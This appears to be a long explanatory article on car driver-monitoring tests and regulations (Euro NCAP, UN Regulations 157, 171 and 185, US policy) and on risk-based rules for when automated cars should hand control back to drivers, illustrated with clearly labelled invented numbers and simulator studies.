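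Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) combines a technical file from the carmaker with spot checks. Laboratories test about half of the places a driver might look, chosen at random. The test driver sometimes turns the whole head and sometimes moves only the eyes, a movement that a system tracking only head position would miss. For each test, the driver wears a randomly chosen cap, close-fitting hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. The random choices make it harder for a carmaker to design a system just to pass.

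But the checks have gaps. Test drivers imitate sleep by closing their eyes with their heads upright, but real sleepers may nod or keep their eyes partly open. For drowsiness and intoxication, Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's file unless it decides to investigate. The spot checks take place without low sun or strong shadows, so evidence about difficult light also comes largely from the carmaker. Laboratories switch off automatic lane centring for the timing tests. A separate grading of assisted driving covers the monitoring of Level 2 drivers, and a car must score at least 50 percent there to earn monitoring points.

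The phone tests exclude the central part of the windscreen view, straight ahead of the driver. The Philadelphia driver's phone may have been there, so a car could get full marks in these tests and still fail to detect it.

The tests also leave a gap for drivers in dark sunglasses. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work at night and with lenses that let through more than 70 percent of the light the camera uses. If the lenses let through less than 15 percent, the car may stop monitoring as long as it informs the driver within 10 seconds, which doesn't help a driver who is already asleep. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) describes such a case on a Canadian mountain pass. IIHS's approach is safer because the automation won't start if the camera can't see the driver's face.

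Nine cars earned five stars in Euro NCAP's November 2026 round, according to alVolante's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The stars rate the whole car, including its crash protection, so they are weak evidence of how well any one car monitors its driver.

### What European rules require

Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but the European Union has required all new cars to have a drowsiness warning since July 2024. Carmakers can base this warning on irregular steering. Since July 2026, new cars have also needed a distraction warning that monitors the driver's gaze, whether the driver or a Level 2 system is steering, as the NTSB notes.

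UN Regulation 171 also requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the process took 18 months and involved more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million km of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before switching the system on. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves.

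RDW has kept the safety assessment behind that certificate confidential as a commercial secret, at Tesla's request. Five other countries now rely on the assessment, but outsiders can't check how RDW tested the monitoring or how often it missed an inattentive driver. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of the camera's weaknesses would help people fool it, but RDW could publish its test methods and detection rates without revealing Tesla's software.

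The published mileage does not show how well the camera works when an owner stops watching. Even if the cars had covered 1.6 million km without a serious crash, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that such crashes happen no more than about once every 530,000 km. In early September, Popa reported that an EU-wide vote on the system was expected in October.

### No American standard

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring and doesn't require Level 2 cars to have it. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a standard together. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA itself had enough expertise to write one alone. NHTSA presented initial results from its research in November 2025 but has made no regulatory progress.

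In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its earlier requests with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and repeats its alerts often enough to keep looks away from the road short. The request is stricter on phones than Euro NCAP, which makes an exception for a phone held straight ahead. The NTSB also criticised NHTSA for missing a legal deadline to require technology that detects impaired drivers.

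Rules may also have to cover the advice in a warning. According to Popa, Representative Krishnamoorthi objected in his letter about sleeping Tesla drivers to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". A drowsy driver who follows this advice stops driving and supervises the car instead, a monotonous task that may make the drowsiness worse. Euro NCAP allows a better alternative, in which the navigation system suggests places to rest.

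### Do stricter alerts backfire?

The usual argument for lenient timers is that frequent alerts annoy drivers, who then switch the system off. In *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026), Euro NCAP's representative Matthew Avery promises to improve driver assistance that people find irritating.

Drowsiness is rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a driver is drowsy on 10 of 1,000 trips, and the car detects nine of these but also gives a false warning on 5 percent of the other trips. It would give about 50 false warnings and nine correct ones, so roughly 85 percent of its warnings would be wrong, and most drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

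Euro NCAP's test drivers take each car onto public roads and note every distraction alert they get while watching the road and every drowsiness alert they get while feeling wide awake. If these false alarms are a serious problem, the car can lose its points for monitoring. The procedure gives no maximum number of false alarms, so carmakers can't know the exact limit and buyers can't compare cars on this measure.

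There is little evidence about how many drivers switch monitoring off because of its alerts. Most Level 2 owners surveyed in 2021 who had received attention reminders did not find them annoying. But the survey left out people who hardly ever used their system, some of whom may have stopped using it because of the reminders.

The consequences also depend on what the driver switches off. Someone who gives up Level 2 automation goes back to steering, and drivers in the Volvo trial were less distracted when they did. It may therefore do no harm if an annoyed driver stops using the automation. But a driver who disables the distraction warning for manual driving loses protection and gets nothing in return.

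Euro NCAP tries to prevent this by requiring monitoring to come on at the start of every trip and to take more than a quick button press to switch off. To avoid annoying drivers, however, it allows a car that makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive when the driver is distracted to stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged the first. If a carmaker applied this to Level 2 driving, someone who acknowledged an alert and went back to the navigation screen, as the San Antonio driver did, might not get another.

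## Models and rules for deciding whether to hand control back

Even if a monitoring system correctly detects that the driver is drowsy, a Level 3 car nearing the end of its operating conditions has to hand back control now, wait and hand it back later, or stop. If it hands back control now, the drowsy driver may crash. If it waits, the software may crash in rain its sensors can't cope with. If it stops on the motorway, other traffic may hit it.

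### Weighing the options

One way to choose is to compare the risks, weighted by how severe a crash would be. The car should hand back control if

*p*(miss) × *s*(miss) + *p*(upset) × *s*(upset) < *p*(car) × *s*(car)

Here *p*(miss) is the chance of a crash because the driver misses the hazard, *p*(upset) is the chance of a crash because the driver's steering or pedal inputs destabilise the car, and *p*(car) is the chance of a crash if the car carries on or stops, whichever is safer. Each *s* is the severity of that kind of crash.

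The next table uses invented numbers and treats all crashes as equally severe. Stopping in the lane carries a 5 percent risk.

| Driver and road | Driver misses the hazard | Driver upsets the car | Total risk of handing back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, straight road | 1% | 2% | 3% | Hand back |
| Drowsy, straight road | 15% | 2% | 17% | Stop |
| Alert, fast bend | 1% | 8% | 9% | Wait for the straight, if the car can |

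In the bend, handing back control is riskier than stopping, even though the driver is alert. On the straight that follows, handing back would carry only a 3 percent risk, so waiting is better than stopping if driving through the bend adds less than 2 percentage points of risk. If the software has already lost track of the lane, the car can't wait and should stop.

This result depends on the assumption that all crashes are equally severe. Another vehicle may hit a stopped car at full speed, as in San Antonio. If such crashes were twice as severe as the others, stopping would count as 10 instead of 5, and handing back control in the bend, at 9, would be slightly better.

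Experiments give only a rough guide to these probabilities. On the Swedish test track, 28 percent of drivers hit the obstacle, but they were supervising a car that gave no takeover request. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* cites a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which fatigued drivers with a 5-second time budget took over less well than alert ones and had a higher crash risk. This result supports treating fatigued and alert drivers differently, but it doesn't establish figures such as 15 and 1 percent for real roads.

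The chance that a driver will destabilize the car when taking over is even less certain. Researchers have measured jerky steering and overshooting after a takeover, mostly in simulators or at low speed, but not how often ordinary drivers lose control. The risk of stopping in a lane can't be estimated from crash reports, because they leave out the times a car stopped and nothing hit it.

### Predicting how a driver will respond

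Suppose 80 percent of drivers at a given point in a trip are alert and 20 percent are drowsy, but a car on a straight road cannot detect which its driver is. If handing back control carries a 3 percent risk with an alert driver and a 17 percent risk with a drowsy one, the average risk is 5.8 percent (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 17). Stopping carries a 5 percent risk, so the car should always stop. If it could identify drowsy drivers perfectly and stop only for them, the average risk would fall to 3.4 percent (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5).

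The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a prototype in which a neural network predicts how the driver will respond to a takeover request, and conventional software uses the prediction to choose alerts. Researchers from the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York worked on the Safe-SCAD project.

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues describe the neural network in *DeepTake* (2020). They put 20 people aged 18 to 30 at a desktop steering wheel in front of a 30-inch monitor. While the simulated car drove, participants talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic. Glasses tracked their eyes, and a wearable sensor measured their pulse and the electrical conductance of their skin. Each person faced 45 events: 18 correct takeover requests, 18 false alarms and nine hazards that the car did not announce. The researchers excluded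 three people because of missing data.

The network used data from the 10 seconds before each request, including the car's speed and position and the driver's current task. It predicted whether the driver would take over, how long this would take (under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or longer), and how well the driver would steer around the obstacle.

| Prediction | Neural network | Best other method | Logistic regression |
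|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver takes over | 96% | 92% | 77% |
| Takeover time, three classes | 93% | 73% | 47% |
| Takeover quality, three classes | 83% | 82% | 65% |

Accuracy fell to 77 percent when the researchers divided takeover times into five classes. The three-class version is too coarse for many decisions, because a driver in its middle class might need 2.6 or 6.1 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 m in the 3.5 seconds between those times.

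The researchers' measure of takeover quality is a poor substitute for the risk of destabilizing the car. They rated each takeover by how far the car moved sideways, and gave the lowest rating to drivers who stayed in their lane, because the obstacle was blocking it. But drivers who brake and stop short of the obstacle also stay in the lane, as do drivers who correctly ignore a false alarm. If the researchers labelled the false alarms in the same way, the network learned to classify some good decisions as bad.

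Even 96 percent accuracy may be too low for a handback decision. Suppose 4 percent of the drivers whom the network classifies as willing to take over fail to respond. Adding the 2 percent chance of upsetting the car gives a risk of 6 percent, which is higher than the risk of stopping. The actual share of drivers who fail to respond could be higher or lower than 4 percent, because it depends on how common unresponsive drivers are. Feng, who led Safe-SCAD, now wants researchers to examine false predictions of readiness as well as average accuracy.

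The network used data from only 17 young adults, and the experiment varied their tasks rather than their drowsiness. It also used questionnaire answers about stress and workload, which a car could hardly collect before every request. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the network offline and without data from real roads.

### Choosing alerts with a fallible predictor

Safe-SCAD's alert software issues visual, acoustic or haptic alerts when the driver's attention is too low. To design it, the team first used mathematical analysis to estimate the neural network's uncertainty, then generated alerting rules that would meet set safety requirements despite the network's errors.

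An invented example shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose a driver is inattentive 20 percent of the time, the network recognises 90 percent of this inattention, and alerts restore attention in 80 percent of the cases it recognises. The driver is then inattentive 5.6 percent of the time, which is within a limit of 6 percent. If low sun cut the recognition rate to 60 percent, the figure would rise to 10.4 percent. The guarantee would no longer hold, even though the mathematics was correct, because it assumed a recognition rate that the network didn't achieve on the road.

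The team tested the prototype in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia, according to the University of York's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report*. The prototype's alerts could make drivers less likely to miss a hazard, but a car also needs a plan for drivers who don't respond.

### Asking the driver

A car could also ask the driver a question, such as which lane is open ahead. Feng describes the decision that follows as a choice between continuing to prepare the driver, requesting a takeover and keeping control. A question is worth asking only if the answer improves the decision enough to justify the attention and time it takes.

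With the same mix of 80 percent alert and 20 percent drowsy drivers, an answer that always showed which drivers were alert would reduce the risk from 5 percent to 3.4 percent. Asking the question would then be worthwhile if it added less than 1.6 percentage points of risk by using up time or distracting the driver. If half of the drowsy drivers answered convincingly and the car handed control to them, the average risk would be 4.6 percent, and asking would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.4 percentage points.

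Feng also recommends testing readiness predictors with styles of questioning absent from their training data, because a predictor that works well for new drivers can still fail when the car prompts them differently.

### When the hazard matters more than the task

In *When Context Dominates*, a July 2026 simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, the hazard affected the takeover more than the driver's secondary task did. The 38 participants had to take over because either a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed car blocked the left lane. Before the request to take over, they had no task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task.

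After their first steering or pedal input, drivers took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed car. They braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian. The secondary tasks did not significantly affect how long the manoeuvre took.

This is a good reason to include the road ahead in a handback decision, but it doesn't show that the driver's state is unimportant. Azimi and colleagues started timing at the driver's first input, so their figures exclude any delay in noticing the request or reaching for the controls. None of the tasks took drivers' eyes off the road, and the experiment did not compare drowsy drivers with alert ones. The estimate for conversation is also imprecise, as talking could have shortened the manoeuvre by as much as 2.8 seconds or lengthened it by as much as 2 seconds.

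The size of the difference between hazards is uncertain too. The pedestrian generally came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crashed car. Drivers may also have spent some of the 15 seconds waiting to see what the pedestrian would do.

The drivers' bodily signals were harder to interpret than their driving. Participants reported less mental demand with the memory task than with no task, and their skin showed fewer bursts of electrical activity, although a demanding task would normally increase both. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching automation with nothing else to do is itself demanding. A car that assumed drivers were ready because they had no other task could therefore be wrong. The researchers did not build a predictor, so their study can't show how accurately any of these signals would predict a bad takeover.

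### Giving slower drivers more time

If a car can predict a driver's takeover time, it can issue the request earlier for someone who is likely to be slow. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* proposes a formula for this. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. At 100 km/h this gives:

| Predicted takeover time | Time budget | Distance covered |
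|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 232 m |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 260 m |
| 3.5 s | 8.80 s | 244 m |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 286 m |

Around 3 seconds, the formula oddly gives a slightly slower driver almost a second less. A real system would need to smooth out this jump.

The figures come from 57 people who each took over nine times in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. A crash blocked the lane, and everyone had a time budget of 7 seconds. Afterwards, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. The researchers calculated each driver's buffer, the time left after taking over. Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were associated with the best combination of gentle manoeuvres, low perceived risk and satisfaction.

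However, the researchers did not assign these buffers. Every driver had a fixed 7 seconds, so only those who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had long buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. These faster drivers may also have been more skilful or have met lighter traffic, so the experiment can't show that slower drivers would do equally well if the car gave them more time.

The formula's time budgets were on average 13 percent closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed 7 seconds was. This is weak evidence for adapting to each driver, because most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, and a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have come closer. The researchers derived the formula from the same drivers' preferences, and nobody drove with the adaptive budgets. They intend the method for situations that aren't urgent.

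### UN Regulation 157

Regulators have to set requirements without knowing most of these probabilities. UN Regulation 157 contains the main international rules for Level 3 on motorways. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h, but only cars that can change lanes by themselves during a minimal risk manoeuvre may exceed 60 km/h.

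A takeover under the regulation goes through these stages:

1. *Automated driving.* The car must manage all situations, including failures. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system may operate, which Ford's Level 2 cruise control was not designed to do.
2. *Takeover request.* The car issues a request before an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, or when it meets something unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Films, email and anything else on the car's own displays must stop immediately.
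3. *Transition.* The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver. It also controls the wipers, demister and lights as needed to help the driver take over.
4. *Takeover or stop.* The request leads either to the driver resuming control or to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Mercedes-Benz gave drivers 10 seconds to resume control, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 m in 10 seconds. It must be able to drive that distance safely on its own, because the driver may do nothing until the last moment.

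Some hazards leave no time to ask the driver to take over. Under the regulation, a collision is imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 120 km/h, this applies when a stationary obstacle is less than 111 m away, a distance the car covers in 3.3 seconds. The car must then brake or swerve by itself. Handing back control at that point would give the driver about as much time as participants had on the Swedish test track.

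### How the car stops

A minimal risk manoeuvre can also begin without a request, if the automation or the car itself has a severe failure. The car may stop on a hard shoulder, in a refuge area, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. It normally has to wait at least 3 seconds before starting to change lanes, with exceptions such as when the shoulder is about to end or the change would be as safe as an ordinary one. It indicates before moving over and then switches its hazard lights back on.

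The regulation accepts slightly more risk in lane changes during a minimal risk manoeuvre than in ordinary ones. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to keep that braking to 3.7 m/s² or less, and it may leave a gap of only half a second when moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder. This makes sense if stopping in a fast lane is more dangerous than making another driver brake a little harder. In the decision rule, a car that can reach the shoulder has a lower *p*(car), which weakens the case for handing control to a driver who may not be ready.

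### The 2026 rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, including those in cars without a steering wheel. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Carmakers must also monitor and report how their cars perform on the road. The forum amended about 90 existing regulations at the same time. A paper from the Council of the European Union lists Regulation 157 among those due for amendment.

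The new UN Regulation No. 185 relies more on the carmaker's own safety case than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Shortly before the vote, negotiators were still changing the requirements for fallback, which is what happens when the automation can't continue.

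This approach suits handback decisions because no single time budget is right for every driver and road. But it makes the decisions harder for outsiders to check, especially if authorities keep the evidence confidential, as the Dutch authority did with Tesla's. Reports on cars already in use could eventually supply some of the missing probabilities, but only if they count successful takeovers and uneventful stops as well as crashes.

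### Who has the last word?

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system "at any time". There are good arguments for this principle. The software may have missed the obstacle that the driver is swerving to avoid, and a car that resisted would then cause the crash. Drivers also find it easier to remember that the car always obeys them than to learn a list of exceptions. And it would be unfair to hold people responsible for a car they could not control.

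Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human-machine systems, argues instead that a car may reject or soften an input if the driver is incapable of driving. An unconscious driver who slumps onto the wheel has not decided anything, so acting on that input does not respect the driver's authority. If medical evidence showed that the driver in the Katy crash was unconscious, few people would say the car should have responded to the accelerator.

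How well this would work depends on how reliably the car can recognise an incapable driver. Suppose that, of 10,000 firm inputs, capable drivers make 9,990 and incapable drivers make ten. The software correctly refuses nine of the ten, but also wrongly refuses 1 percent of the capable drivers' inputs, or about 100. If half of the nine would have led to a crash, refusing them prevents 4.5 crashes. If one in 20 of the wrongful refusals causes a crash, the software causes five. It would then cause slightly more crashes than it prevents, even though it classifies the driver correctly for about 99 percent of inputs.

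Softening an input is less drastic than refusing it, because a capable driver can push through the resistance. If softening prevented three crashes and caused one, it would be better than obeying every input or refusing some. The car could also require two kinds of evidence before it intervenes, such as closed eyes and a detected obstacle in the direction the driver is steering. That would reduce mistaken interventions, but the car would obey an unconscious driver whenever it failed to detect the obstacle.

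Under Regulation 157, the system stays active during an override, so a car could respond to the driver's input but not count the takeover as complete until there was better evidence that the driver was ready.

### Liability and the timing of a handback

Under UN Regulation 171, a driver using a Level 2 system remains fully responsible for controlling the car. Under Regulation 157, the system drives instead of the driver, but national rules still govern how drivers must behave while using it. The car must carry a recorder that shows how the driver and the system interacted, so investigators should be able to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

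Knowing who was in control is not enough to decide who should pay for a crash. If liability passed to the driver at handback, a carmaker could save money by choosing the more dangerous option. In the fast bend, stopping carries a 5 percent risk of a crash, for which the carmaker would be liable. Handing back carries a 9 percent risk, but the driver would be liable.

The law could remove this incentive by keeping the carmaker liable after the handback, either for a set period or for as long as its own data showed that the driver wasn't ready. A set period would be easier to apply, but it could make the carmaker pay for a reckless driver's mistakes. A readiness test would be fairer, but it might discourage carmakers from recording evidence that a court could use against them.

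### The case for skipping Level 3

Because of these difficulties, some people argue that carmakers should skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. A car that meets Regulation 157 at motorway speed must already drive without supervision, deal with emergencies, and change lanes and stop if the driver doesn't respond. It therefore needs much of the engineering of a Level 4 motorway car, but the driver still has to stay awake and available, which takes away part of what they paid for.

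The main argument against a car that never hands back control is that stopping is sometimes riskier than asking the driver to take over. In the invented example, handing control to an alert driver on a straight road carries a 3 percent risk of a crash, while stopping in the lane carries a 5 percent risk. A car that never handed back control would therefore crash more often in that situation. If engineers reduced the risk of stopping to 2 percent, perhaps by ensuring the car could always reach a hard shoulder or service area, the car would no longer need even an alert driver to take over. It could still offer control to a driver who wanted to continue the trip.

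Skipping Level 3 improves safety only if carmakers replace it with Level 4. For now, BMW and Mercedes have replaced it with hands-free Level 2 systems.
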